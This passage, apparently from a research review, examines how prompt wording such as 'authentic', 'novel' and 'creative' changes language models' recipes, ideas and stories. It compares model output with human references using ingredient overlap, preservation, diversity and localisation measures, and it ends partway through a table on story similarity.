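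In these eight models, tradition words did not reliably bring recipes closer to the human references than novelty words did. Adding "authentic" to a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to get something more like the recipes people already publish. The data don't show whether the model failed to recognise the word's meaning, recognised it but lacked the recipe, or changed the dish in a way the metrics don't detect.

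### How would people use these words?

A fair test of the models also requires knowing how human recipes differ when they carry the same labels. Carichon and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers ask models for traditional Moroccan or Venezuelan couscous, but neither of their papers compares human recipes with different labels. They matched recipes to dishes by title, so they could search the same titles for words such as "authentic" and "traditional". Few home cooks title a recipe "novel", so the search for creative recipes would also need words such as "twist" or "fusion".

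Suppose human recipes labelled authentic averaged 0.38 on Uniqueness and those labelled creative averaged 0.44. A model that scored the same for both would then lack a distinction that human cooks make. If both human groups averaged 0.41, the models' unchanged scores would match human practice, and the problem would be the labels or the metric. The comparison would have to control for recipe length, because people who call a recipe authentic may also explain it in more detail.

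No human judges rated the models' recipes for authenticity either. The metrics cover only the cooking instructions, so judges might notice changes elsewhere, as a model could respond to "authentic" mainly in the title or ingredient list. But presentation can also sway judges. O'Connor and colleagues gave 96 people four identical pieces of chocolate with descriptions that suggested different kinds of authenticity. Across this experiment and their two other studies, they found that each kind made a product more appealing. Judges of model recipes should therefore see them without the keyword or any promotional wording.

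*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) offers one way to organise such ratings. It measures how important people consider different aspects of their own culture, and then how closely a model's answers match those priorities. For couscous, researchers could ask Moroccan cooks how much the steaming, the broth and the choice of vegetables matter, and then check whether adding "authentic" to the prompt makes a model more likely to get the important parts right. Having people judge creative recipes is also practical. In *Cooking Up Creativity*, Mizrahi (2026) used domain experts to evaluate recipes from a system that recombines parts of existing ones, and found them more novel and diverse than GPT-4o's.

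The most direct test would be to show a Moroccan cook two couscous recipes by the same model, one prompted with "authentic" and one with "novel", and ask which is more authentic. If the keyword made no difference that cooks could recognise, they would pick the "authentic" recipe about half the time. With 100 independent pairs, 40 to 60 such picks would be consistent with guessing, while 75 would be good evidence that the word had changed something the metrics missed.

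## Do instructions to be creative work better in other tasks?

Telling a model to be creative tends to make its answers score as more original in tests with everyday objects, stories and slogans. Swapping one word for another does little, just as changing "authentic" to "novel" did little in the recipe prompts. The larger gains come mostly from longer instructions, such as those that rule out obvious answers. Variety is harder to get than originality, because answers can all score as more original and still resemble one another.

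Much of the evidence comes from the Alternative Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list uses for an everyday object. Eating with a fork would score low, and making a wind chime from forks would score higher. The task isn't tied to a particular country, so it can show whether wording about creativity changes a model's output, but not whether the change suits a culture.

### Higher scores, similar answers

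Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the task to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. The objects were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. They tested the models under four system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before the user's request. The default prompt described a helpful assistant. The "more creative" prompt asked for imaginative, outside-the-box answers. The "very creative" prompt added that the model was about to take a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score. The last prompt asked for answers that were "unoriginal, bland, and soulless".

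Originality here is the embedding distance between the object and the proposed use. Output diversity is the average distance between the answers of different models, or of different people.

| | Originality | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Models, default prompt | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Models, more creative | 0.733 | 0.503 |
| Models, very creative | 0.754 | 0.576 |
| Models, not creative | 0.702 | 0.492 |
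| Humans | 0.695 | 0.738 |

The models scored slightly higher than people on originality even with the default prompt, and the creative prompts increased the difference. The models' outputs also became more diverse, but the strongest prompt closed only about two fifths of the diversity gap with humans. Someone who tries a second company's model for a different idea may therefore get a very similar one.

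Asking for bland answers also raised output diversity, by 0.033, three quarters of the gain from the "more creative" prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing the default instruction with almost anything else. The "very creative" prompt combines creative wording with a test and a reward, and the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

The format of the question mattered about as much as the creative wording. When Wenger and Kenett asked for short sentences or phrases and gave three sample answers, the models scored 0.744 on originality. The score fell to 0.711 when they removed the samples and allowed single words, to bring the answers closer to human length. This drop of 0.033 is larger than the 0.022 gain from the "more creative" prompt. If creative prompts also lead models to write longer answers, part of the gain in originality may come from length.

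### How much depends on the prompt?

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model, which gave 12,000 responses. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5. The researchers then worked out how much of the variance (how widely the results were spread) came from each source.

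| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance (same prompt, same model) | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8 per cent is what remains after subtracting the three shares that the paper reports for the number of ideas.

The prompt's 36 per cent share need not contradict the recipe result, because the two studies varied different things. All ten bottle prompts already asked for "original and creative" ideas, so the experiment tested the effect of changing the rest of the prompt, not of adding or removing that request.

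Three of the prompts account for most of the effect. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and its answers averaged 3.89. Another listed fields to draw on, such as art, survival and science fiction, and told the model to be bold and weird (3.88). The third ruled out generic uses such as holding water (3.81). The other seven averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. One of these was full of typing errors and scored 3.48, against 3.49 for the plain baseline. Without the three strong prompts, the prompt's share of the variance in originality would fall from 36 to about 9 per cent, according to an estimate from the paper's table of averages. A different set of prompts could therefore give a very different figure.

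The closest match to the recipe keywords is a reworded baseline that asked for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas". It averaged 3.63, a gain of 0.14 points. Haase and colleagues treat this as a minor variation without a significant effect, but all 12 models scored higher with it, by 0.06 to 0.21 points. Near-synonyms of "creative" seem to raise scores slightly but consistently on this task, whereas the novelty words in the recipe study did not consistently raise or lower scores.

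The prompt about the most creative person is harder to reconcile with the recipe result, because it had the largest average effect despite containing no advice about bottles. The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 rose from 3.52 to 4.39, while Llama 3.3 rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. Gemma 3 27B, which the recipe study also tested, rose from 3.30 to 3.84. Its weak response to the recipe keywords therefore can't be explained by a general failure to respond to creative wording. The difference more likely comes from the strength of the wording, the task or the scoring.

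The scoring methods could affect the results. The bottle scorer rates originality directly, whereas the recipe metrics compare words, so they could miss an inventive recipe written in ordinary vocabulary. The bottle scorer also tends to give longer ideas higher scores (a correlation of 0.35). Haase and colleagues found that the ranking of the models held up well after they adjusted for length, but that check doesn't show whether longer ideas explain some of the three strong prompts' advantage.

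### The same instruction given to people

Psychologists have long known that instructions to be creative also affect people. On tests such as the Alternative Uses Task, people told to be creative tend to give fewer but more original answers, presumably because they hold back the obvious ones.

Some of the bottle prompts produced a similar trade-off. The models listed an average of 58 ideas with the baseline prompt, but 20 when told they were the most creative person on the planet and 24 when told to avoid generic uses. A prompt that listed fields to draw on largely avoided this trade-off. It raised originality almost as much as the creative-person prompt, and the models still listed 55 ideas.

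The comparison with people is loose. Psychologists compare people who were told to be creative with people who were not, but every prompt in the bottle study includes a request for creative ideas. Wenger and Kenett varied the instruction, but only for the models. A closer comparison would give people and models the same question, with and without an instruction to be creative, and measure originality, number of ideas and output diversity for both.

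### Adjectives that change the task

An adjective in a prompt can describe how the model should approach a task or what it should produce. In "design a creative irrigation system", the adjective describes only the approach. In "design an edible irrigation system", it changes the thing to be designed, so the usual answers no longer fit. In a recipe prompt, "novel" describes the approach and "Jamaican" describes the dish.

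*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested both adjectives that change the task and different ways of asking for ideas. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, who ran the recipe study, also worked on this one. The researchers wrote 81 design briefs on subjects such as irrigation systems and buying train tickets online. They gave each brief six adjectives, one positive and one negative at each of three levels. The levels (traditional, atypical and surprising) describe how readily people associate the adjective with the subject. Five models then listed ideas for every version of each brief, including one without an adjective, under 25 different prompts.

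Three of the measures matter most here:

- Novelty is an idea's distance from the nearest idea that the model gave for the plain brief under two simple control prompts.
- Rarity is its distance from the nearest idea among those the model gave for the same version of the brief under all 25 prompts.
- Output diversity is the average distance between each idea in a list and its nearest neighbour in that list.

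Surprising adjectives raised novelty and rarity but lowered output diversity, so the ideas were further from the usual ones but closer to one another. The same combination occurs in sets of national recipes that are too different from the usual recipes and too similar to one another. Diversity probably fell because the adjective narrows the task, as when an irrigation system has to be edible and so must be made of food.

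The rise in novelty is less impressive than it sounds, because novelty is measured against ideas for the brief without an adjective. Even a dull idea for an edible irrigation system will be far from every idea for an ordinary one. Rarity is a fairer measure because it compares ideas for the same version of the brief. The link between surprise and novelty is also weaker than the paper suggests. In its tests, ideas from surprising and atypical adjectives differed significantly in rarity but not in novelty (p = 0.69).

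The 25 prompts test the other kind of wording, which doesn't change the subject. Both control prompts already asked for creative solutions, as in the bottle study. Some of the others guided the model through established methods for generating ideas, and four were written for language models. Compared with the first control prompt, the best of those four raised average novelty from 0.468 to 0.525, rarity from 0.237 to 0.294, and output diversity from 0.433 to 0.460, while the lists stayed about as long. A prompt based on TRIZ, an engineering method for solving design problems, reached a higher novelty of 0.542, but with about nine ideas per list instead of 24.

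The novelty measure is biased against the control prompts, because the reference ideas come from them. Two lists from the same prompt are likely to overlap, so almost any other prompt should look more novel. The gain in rarity is therefore better evidence than the gain in novelty that the special prompts worked.

Carichon and colleagues suggest that explicitly asking models to leave the usual categories of ideas, along with using words such as "wild" and "unconventional", had more effect than the step-by-step methods. They didn't test the words separately, so this remains a hypothesis. Even with these prompts, all five models' ideas leaned towards digital technology.

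### What a request for novelty costs

A model can easily satisfy a request for novelty by writing something strange. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore measured originality and quality separately. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that don't appear in the model's training data. This requires a model whose training data is public, so they used OLMo-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o rated quality, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task.

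They gave the model 250 prompts for each of three tasks: completing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with unusual tools. They then repeated the test with a prompt that defined novelty and asked for it. The originality figures below are for sequences of five words.

| Task | Quality, plain prompt | Quality, asked for novelty | Originality, plain prompt | Originality, asked for novelty |
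|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| Poetry | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.715 |
| Tool use | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.524 |

Quality fell on all three tasks. Originality rose a little for stories and poetry but fell for tool use, where the request made the answers worse on both counts. Padmakumar and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean:

Novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

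The combined measure is the harmonic mean of quality and originality, which gives more weight to the lower score. A text with a quality of 0.8 and an originality of 0.4 gets 0.53, less than the ordinary average of 0.6. On this measure, asking for novelty slightly raised scores for stories and poetry and lowered them for tool use.

Like the recipe metrics, the originality score is based on wording, so a familiar plot told in new words counts as original. The result also comes from one small model, and other evidence suggests that quality need not fall.

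He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, compared standard prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for creative content. A model rated the stories for usefulness, originality and surprise, and the average of the three scores was higher with the creative prompts for every model tested. On programming tasks, where usefulness means the code works, the average rose for most models but fell for QwQ-32B. The researchers suggest the instruction may have led this model away from correct solutions.

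The story scores partly measure whether the models followed instructions. A story prompt printed in the paper includes instructions to avoid clichés and add an unexpected turn, and the rating scheme rewards both. High ratings also don't show that the stories differ from one another.

Before researchers turned to detailed prompts, they usually sought more creative output by raising the temperature. Haase and colleagues note that its effects vary between models, citing a 2024 paper by Peeperkorn and colleagues. Padmakumar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2.0 in the version of OLMo-7B without instruction tuning. Originality kept rising, but above a certain temperature, which differed between tasks, quality fell so much that the combined score dropped. Changing the prompt can add more variety than raising the temperature. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) picked one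 of ten system prompts at random for each answer, which raised judged diversity from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5 but lowered quality from 3.72 to 3.30.

### Asking for an answer that others won't give

A model asked 150 times for a novel answer may keep giving the same unusual idea, because nothing in the request refers to its other answers.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested a way round this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their 12 tasks covered very short stories, alternative uses and slogans, and each model wrote 150 answers per task in each condition. The baseline prompt already asked for a novel and appropriate response. A second version added that it should "stand out from other responses" that the same task might produce, without showing the model any of those responses.

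The extra sentence raised the average embedding distance between answers by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. Automatic quality scores also rose, by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. For slogans, the quality score only measures how rarely their phrases appear in the other slogans, so it overlaps with diversity, but the gain in quality remained when the researchers left the slogans out. These results suggest that newer models can become more varied without the loss of quality seen in OLMo, although quality was only scored automatically and no human readers judged the answers.

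Adding a planning step increased variety much more than the "stand out" instruction alone. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each model to propose five broad directions for a task, then requested 30 answers in each direction. Together with the "stand out" instruction, this raised the average distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.25 for Claude, roughly three to four times the gain from the instruction alone. They also grouped the answers by meaning and measured how evenly each set covered the groups. On average, about seven answers from the planned sets covered the groups as evenly as all 150 baseline answers. With the "stand out" instruction alone, it took about 18.

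The models could therefore produce more varied answers than they gave by default, but the word "novel" in the baseline prompt was not enough to elicit them. The same may be true of recipes. A request for a novel couscous doesn't specify how the dish should differ, whereas a plan could call for one version that uses a different cooking method and another for a different occasion. The idea tests can't show whether those versions would suit Jamaica or Japan, because none of them measured cultural fit.

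### Words for tradition

These experiments tested requests for novelty, not the effect of adding "authentic" or "traditional" to a prompt, so they deal with only half of the recipe comparison. In *IDEAFix*, "traditional" is a label for adjectives that people readily associate with a subject, so the results for that group don't show how models respond to the word itself. The system prompt for bland answers can't substitute for such a test either, because it lowered originality only from 0.711 to 0.702, and because a traditional story can be vivid and unlike a model's default style.

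This evidence doesn't show whether tradition words work better in stories or images than in recipes. A blind comparison like the one for couscous would help to answer that. Readers who grew up with stories about Anansi, the trickster spider of Jamaican folklore, could judge a model's traditional and novel Jamaican folk tales, and people from a given country could judge pictures of a wedding or a family meal there.

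## Do models adapt the dish or swap in national ingredients?

The divergence metrics can't distinguish adapting a dish, which keeps part of the original, from replacing most of it with another country's food. Carichon and colleagues therefore also compared the ingredients that human cooks and models use. In their example, a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous, the human recipe mixes Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's uses mostly Jamaican ones and very little from the Moroccan references.

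Human cooks don't always strike this balance. Carichon and colleagues (2025) print a human-written recipe for "Jamaican Chicken Couscous" that uses couscous, chicken, jerk seasoning (a Jamaican spice mix), pineapple, cilantro, flour, salt and oil. It shares only couscous and oil with the Moroccan recipe they print with it, which uses lamb, onion, garlic, carrot, tomatoes and peas. Judged by its ingredients, the Jamaican recipe looks much like the swapping that the later paper criticises in models. But the cook also changed the method, stirring the couscous into boiling pineapple instead of preparing it separately, which an ingredient list doesn't show.

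### Overlap and preservation

Carichon and colleagues use two measures to compare ingredients with those in the reference set:

Overlap = (ingredients found in both) / (ingredients in the new recipes)

Preservation = (ingredients found in both) / (ingredients in the reference set)

Suppose the Moroccan references use ten ingredients, and a new recipe has eight, four of which are among the ten. Its overlap is 50 per cent (four of its eight ingredients) and its preservation is 40 per cent (four of the ten reference ingredients). A couscous with only lamb and onion would have an overlap of 100 per cent but a preservation of 30 per cent, if all three ingredients were among the ten. A recipe that uses only a few familiar ingredients therefore scores high on overlap and low on preservation.

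The models show this pattern. Their ingredients overlapped with the references more than those of human cooks did, but they preserved fewer of the reference ingredients than the human recipes, which preserved nearly all of them. These comparisons cover only recipes from the dish's origin country, such as Moroccan versions of Moroccan couscous, so they do not directly show what a model keeps when it writes a Jamaican version. The paper still presents the human result as a sign that people adapt dishes "without discarding the cultural core".

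The table shows the six models that followed the prompt well. Each cell gives their average, calculated from the paper's regional results, with the lowest and highest values among the models in brackets.

| Region of the dish | Overlap (%) | Preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 88 (81–94) | 85 (83–87) |
| Asia | 88 (80–93) | 83 (82–84) |
| North America | 87 (78–92) | 82 (80–84) |
| Oceania | 93 (86–97) | 81 (78–83) |
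| Africa | 89 (82–94) | 79 (77–82) |
| Europe | 88 (81–94) | 79 (78–80) |
| South America | 92 (87–96) | 73 (72–75) |
| Middle East | 91 (85–95) | 70 (67–72) |

The Middle East has the lowest preservation in the paper's table. The text instead gives East Asia and South America as the lowest regions, but the table has no row for East Asia, so "East Asia" is probably a mistake for "Middle East". The Caribbean has the highest preservation of any region, and Africa's is about the same as Europe's, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that less represented or more distinctive cuisines lose the most ingredients.

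Part of the regional difference could come from the length of the reference lists. If the human references for Middle Eastern dishes include a wider range of ingredients, a model's ingredients are more likely to appear on the list but less likely to cover all of it. That would produce both high overlap and low preservation, as the table shows for the Middle East and South America. Human figures for each region would help settle this, but the paper gives only the models' figures by region.

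### What a missing ingredient means

A preservation rate of 80 per cent can't describe a single recipe, because no cook uses four fifths of all the ingredients that dozens of other cooks have put in the same dish. The researchers must have pooled many recipes. The figures for Oceania support this, since those for all six models are whole multiples of 1/54, ranging from 42/54 to 45/54. The entire row seems to come from one list of 54 ingredients, perhaps for a single dish.

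When recipes are pooled, preservation depends on how varied they are as well as how faithful each one is to the dish. A group of human cooks covers most of the ingredient list because one adds chickpeas and another raisins. A model that answers several dozen similar prompts at a temperature of 0 will repeat itself more and leave more of the list unused, even if each recipe is a good couscous.

Carichon and colleagues say the missing ingredients are ones people consider essential, but the measure seems to count every reference ingredient equally, however many cooks used it. The "Baby Peas" in the printed Moroccan recipe would count as much as the couscous. The two models with the poorest recipes also have the highest preservation in nearly every region where they have figures, with Orion at 86 to 97 per cent and Falcon at 79 to 90 per cent. Noisy lists that mention many foods can evidently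 score well. Weighting each ingredient by the share of references that use it would better show whether the models drop the core of a dish or only its rarer additions.

### New ingredients don't explain the extra divergence

Even in recipes from the origin country, the models diverge more than human cooks, yet their ingredients occur in the references more often than those of human cooks. New ingredients therefore can't be the main reason for the excess divergence. Most of it must come from other words in the instructions, from how often familiar ingredients appear, or from how the recipes combine them.

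A comparison of the two Gemma models supports this. Gemma 3 takes 92 to 96 per cent of its ingredients from the references, depending on the region, while Gemma 2 takes 78 to 87 per cent. If new ingredients drove divergence, Gemma 2 should diverge more. It does on Newness, but Gemma 3 diverges more on the other four metrics.

This argument has a gap, because the overlap figures come from the ingredient lists while the metrics compare the cooking instructions. The models often fail to use the ingredients they list, and they might also mention unlisted foods in the instructions. Checking the overlap for ingredients named in the instructions would close the gap. The argument also applies only to domestic recipes, since a Jamaican couscous could get much more of its divergence from ingredients such as jerk seasoning.

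### Which cuisine does a recipe resemble?

For foreign versions, Carichon and colleagues compared each recipe's ingredients with a profile of each country's ingredients. They weighted the ingredients with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its usual form multiplies how often an ingredient occurs by a measure of its rarity:

Weight = frequency × log(number of countries / number of countries that use the ingredient)

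Onion gets a weight of zero if every country uses it, because log 1 is 0. An ingredient that only a few countries use gets a high weight. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between each recipe and each country's profile, and recorded whether the recipe most resembled the origin country, the variation country or neither.

In this made-up example, four ingredients have weights and everything else is too common to matter.

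| | Couscous | Preserved lemon | Allspice | Scotch bonnet | Similarity to Morocco | Similarity to Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco's profile | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jamaica's profile | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Version A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Version B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Both versions contain couscous and allspice, but replacing the preserved lemon with Scotch bonnet peppers is enough to make the recipe resemble Jamaican cooking more than Moroccan.

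Human recipes were closest to the origin country's profile in both domestic and foreign versions. The models' recipes were much less close to it, and their foreign versions moved towards the variation country. This is better evidence of swapping than preservation is, because it covers the adaptations and gives more weight to distinctive ingredients. The comparison still counts only each recipe's nearest country, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. The result also depends on which recipes went into the profiles, which the paper doesn't specify. If Morocco's profile came largely from its couscous references, any recipe that kept the usual couscous ingredients would look Moroccan.

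This shift seems to conflict with the finding that the models' textual divergence hardly follows cultural distance. If a model fills its Jamaican couscous with Jamaican ingredients, the text should move away from the Moroccan references too. Unused ingredients may partly explain this. The models left listed ingredients out of the instructions most often in foreign versions, so allspice and plantain could appear in the list, and count towards the match with Jamaica, without being used. Much of the New Surprise in human recipes from distant countries comes from new ingredients, so a model that left them out of its instructions would lose much of that signal. Carichon and colleagues don't test this explanation, but recalculating the profiles from the instructions alone would.

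### Wrong countries and common ingredients

Models can also move a recipe towards the wrong cuisine. Their recipe titles often named the wrong country, even when the prompt gave the right one. These errors clustered on a few well-known cuisines, most often those of South Korea, Morocco, Greece, Thailand, Italy, France, China and the United States. Most confusions were between countries in the same region. For example, the models often replaced Spain with Italy, though they also replaced it with Mexico.

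Carichon and colleagues describe these eight countries as the best represented in GlobalFusion. That is only roughly right, since Mexico and Germany have some of the largest numbers of recipes there but are not among the eight. Representation in GlobalFusion is also at most a rough guide to what the models learned in training, which is where their errors come from.

The error rate may include some reasonable titles. A "Jamaican couscous with Moroccan spices" names two countries, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored such cases. Replacing Tunisia with Morocco is more clearly an error, because someone who asks for a Tunisian couscous gets one labelled Moroccan. The language of the prompt can also cause such errors. *The Anthropology of Food* (Riabi, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites a study in which prompts in Russian led models to attribute too many dishes to Russian cuisine. The recipe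 study used only English.

The models also use many of the same basic ingredients everywhere. Of 1.3 million generated recipes, about 30 per cent list salt "to taste", 27 per cent list onion and 23 per cent list garlic. Carichon and colleagues interpret this as a shift from specific ingredients, such as Sichuan pepper or cassava flour, to generic ones. The ingredient ranking alone is weak evidence for that, because it has no figures for human recipes, and human cooks also use a lot of salt and onion. Text cleaning also seems to have shortened some entries, so it may have removed some of the missing detail. "Purpose flour" must have been all-purpose flour, and "powder" could have been chilli, curry or baking powder.

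*Culinary Crossroads* (Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer support because it includes a human comparison. The researchers took 500 Spanish-language recipes from seven Latin American countries and had small open-weight models adapt them for Spain. As a whole, the adapted recipes used a narrower range of ingredients than the originals and relied more on common ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the ingredient lists. Some narrowing is expected when recipes from seven countries all become Spanish. But simply looking up real Spanish recipes narrowed the range less than the models did, so the choice of country can't account for all of the narrowing.

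### Perhaps the user wants a Jamaican dish

Someone who asks for a Jamaican version of couscous may want the shift that Carichon and colleagues count against the models. In the basic prompt, they name couscous and Jamaica but not Morocco, and they ask the model to keep nothing except, by implication, the dish. A Jamaican cook might well read this as an invitation to cook Jamaican food with couscous. The human recipes weren't written in response to that request. Their writers were posting dishes online and probably had readers who wanted to recognise the couscous.

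Hu and colleagues build this view into their scoring. Their CultureScore is the probability that a classifier trained to sort recipes by country assigns to the target country, based on a recipe's title and ingredients. Moving towards the target cuisine raises the score, so a similar classifier would probably score the model's Jamaican couscous higher than a human version that stayed closer to the Moroccan dish. Carichon and colleagues would treat the same difference as a fault in the model.

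Resemblance to the target cuisine is a flawed measure of success. The real Spanish recipes in the study scored about 0.51, while the best system that wrote new ones scored 0.59. The real recipes may have scored lower because the researchers had selected them for their similarity to Latin American dishes. Even so, a classifier can rate a generated recipe as more Spanish than a real one, perhaps because the generated recipe contains more of the ingredients that mark a dish as Spanish. A couscous with jerk seasoning, plantain, Scotch bonnet and rum might score as very Jamaican without being something people in Jamaica would cook.

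The reply therefore weakens the claim that moving towards Jamaica is a failure, but naming the wrong country or listing ingredients that the recipe never uses is still an error. Researchers could test whether the models can't keep the Moroccan part or just weren't asked to by adding a request that the dish remain recognisable to someone who knows Moroccan couscous.

### How earlier work rated adaptations

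*Cultural Adaptation of Recipes* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study of adaptation between Chinese and English recipes. According to Hu and colleagues, this line of work went beyond translation to adjust the format, ingredients and cooking methods, and rated the results on cultural appropriateness and on how well they preserved the original. The model's Jamaican couscous might do well on the first criterion and badly on the second.

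The two criteria conflict. Hu and colleagues measured preservation with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, and found that it correlated negatively with CultureScore. Of the three models they tested without recipes to consult, Gemma 2 9B had the highest CultureScore (0.468) and the lowest preservation (0.370), while Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest CultureScore (0.404) and the highest preservation (0.439).

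Lee, Gim and colleagues (2024), in *Culinary Class Wars*, added a criterion for how well the two sides fit together. They asked six open-weight models to transfer 20 basic dishes, such as pasta and pancakes, to 40 cuisines, which gave 4,800 recipes. Nine models then rated the recipes from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- Authenticity is how well the recipe keeps the essence of the base dish.
- Sensitivity is how well it reflects the target cuisine.
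- Harmony is the overall quality of the recipe and the balance between the other two.

"Authenticity" here means loyalty to the original dish, so an "authentic" Jamaican couscous in this sense would be one that remained couscous.

Sensitivity ratings were much higher than those for authenticity and harmony, which fits the later finding that models move towards the target cuisine. For Ethiopian versions, the models often used berbere, an Ethiopian spice mixture. This seems to have earned good sensitivity ratings, but these versions had the lowest average of all 40 cuisines for both authenticity (3.10) and harmony (3.19). Lee and colleagues suspect that the models added typical elements without regard to how they would suit the dish, and that the judges rewarded the elements just for being there. Kosher versions scored highest on all three criteria, and one of their most frequent words was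 "certified", which may matter to a kosher cook but doesn't change the cooking.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ratings are mainly useful for the distinction they draw. They also show that good judges are hard to find. Llama 2 13B was the judge closest to the human raters, differing from them by only about half a point on each criterion, but those raters weren't culinary experts. Lee and colleagues suggest that people and models with limited knowledge of food tend to be generous judges, so agreement between them is not good evidence that a recipe works.

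### What human judges would need to assess

Fully assessing a Jamaican couscous would take both people who cook Moroccan food, who could decide whether it is still recognisably couscous, and people who cook in Jamaica, who could decide whether its flavours and ingredients make sense there. Both groups should see human and generated versions without knowing which is which. To check CultureScore, Hu and colleagues asked two native Spanish speakers who knew both Spanish and Latin American food to rate 60 recipes. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and CultureScore's agreement with them was 0.59. Even well-informed judges will disagree about cultural fit, so a larger study should report how much they disagree as well as their average rating.

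The judges would also have to check the cooking steps. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier work found that models changed ingredients without adjusting the steps. A cook who replaces lamb with saltfish, for example, has to soak the fish and shorten the cooking time. If the steps still suit lamb, the model has swapped an ingredient without adapting the dish. Experts could catch many such errors by reading the recipe, but they would find more by cooking it.

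Some parts of an adaptation may not appear in the recipe. Riabi and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of food and culture and found that research on language processing mostly treats food as something to recall, translate or retrieve correctly. Anthropology, which they draw on, also studies how people eat, including the rituals around food and the structure of meals. Judges could therefore say who would eat this couscous in Jamaica, on what occasion and with what other dishes. They shouldn't expect every good recipe to have a traditional place in Jamaican life, because dishes spread and people eat them in new ways.

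Researchers could test directly for swapping by hiding the ingredients. They could take one model's couscous recipes for five countries, replace each ingredient with a neutral label such as "meat" or "spice", and ask experienced cooks to match the instructions to the countries. The cooks would do the same with human recipes for those countries, to show how much the instructions alone reveal about national style. If the cooks could match the human recipes but did no better than chance (one in five) with the model's, the model would have changed little beyond the ingredients.

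## Does the same pattern appear in stories, metaphors and images?

When asked for stories from different countries, language models tend to reuse one plot and change the names, food and games, much as they swap national ingredients into recipes. Metaphors and images show another kind of sameness, in which one saying or a few symbols stand for a whole country. Most studies of stories, metaphors and images don't include comparable human work, so they can't show whether the models also stray too far from what people make, as they did with recipes.

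### Changing the names or changing the plot

Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two ways of fitting a story to a country. In templated localisation, the writer inserts cultural markers, such as names, places and foods, into a plot that could happen anywhere. In holistic localisation, the culture also shapes the plot, themes and values. They illustrate both with a story about honesty. In the templated version, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice, Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket practice, and both return the extra change they receive. In the holistic version, Biren is a driver in Mumbai who turns round in heavy traffic to return a bag that a passenger left behind.

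Templated localisation can be appropriate. A publisher adapting a story for readers in another country may want to change only the names and places. But someone who asks for a story for an Indian child hasn't mentioned an existing story to preserve.

To find out which kind models produce, Bhatt and colleagues asked five of them for children's stories on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for 193 nationalities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave 120,625 stories per model. The analysis had four steps:

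1. The researchers scored how strongly each word was tied to each nationality, using a normalised form of the pointwise mutual information from the recipe metrics. "Cricket" scores high for India if it is more common in the Indian stories than in the stories as a whole.
2. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the 193 nationalities a story was for.
3. They masked the 1 per cent of words most strongly tied to each nationality, then 2 per cent and so on, until the classifier did no better than guessing.
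4. They measured how similar the remaining texts were, and compared the result with the original stories and with stories in which they had masked the same number of random words.

On GPT-4o mini's original stories, the classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for guessing. The score fell to the level of guessing once the researchers had masked 11 per cent of the words. For the other models' stories, this took between 9 and 17 per cent. Masking words at random lowered the score more slowly.

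These percentages make the markers seem fewer than they are. The paper's figures on stereotypes imply at least 550 different marker words for India in GPT-4o mini's stories, and at least 330 for China. Besides names and foods, India's markers include "witty", "mystic" and "undisciplined", which could describe a character or belong to a theme. Masking the markers may therefore remove some real cultural difference as well as surface detail.

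The classifier was also at a disadvantage in the third step because it had been trained on complete stories, where a name like Arjun reveals the country, but was then tested on stories without such names. A classifier trained on masked stories might still find national differences in them.

### From shared phrases to a shared plot

One of the two similarity measures in the fourth step is the Jaccard similarity of four-word sequences. It divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the total number of distinct sequences in the two texts. For example, "Mei bought dumplings at the market in Chengdu" and "Arjun bought samosas at the market in Pune" share one sequence ("at the market in") out of nine, so their similarity is 0.11. Once a mask replaces the names, foods and cities, the sentences are identical and the similarity is 1.

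The table gives the average similarity of two stories on the same topic, as a percentage.

| Model | Vocabulary masked | Different countries, original | Different countries, masked | Same country, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
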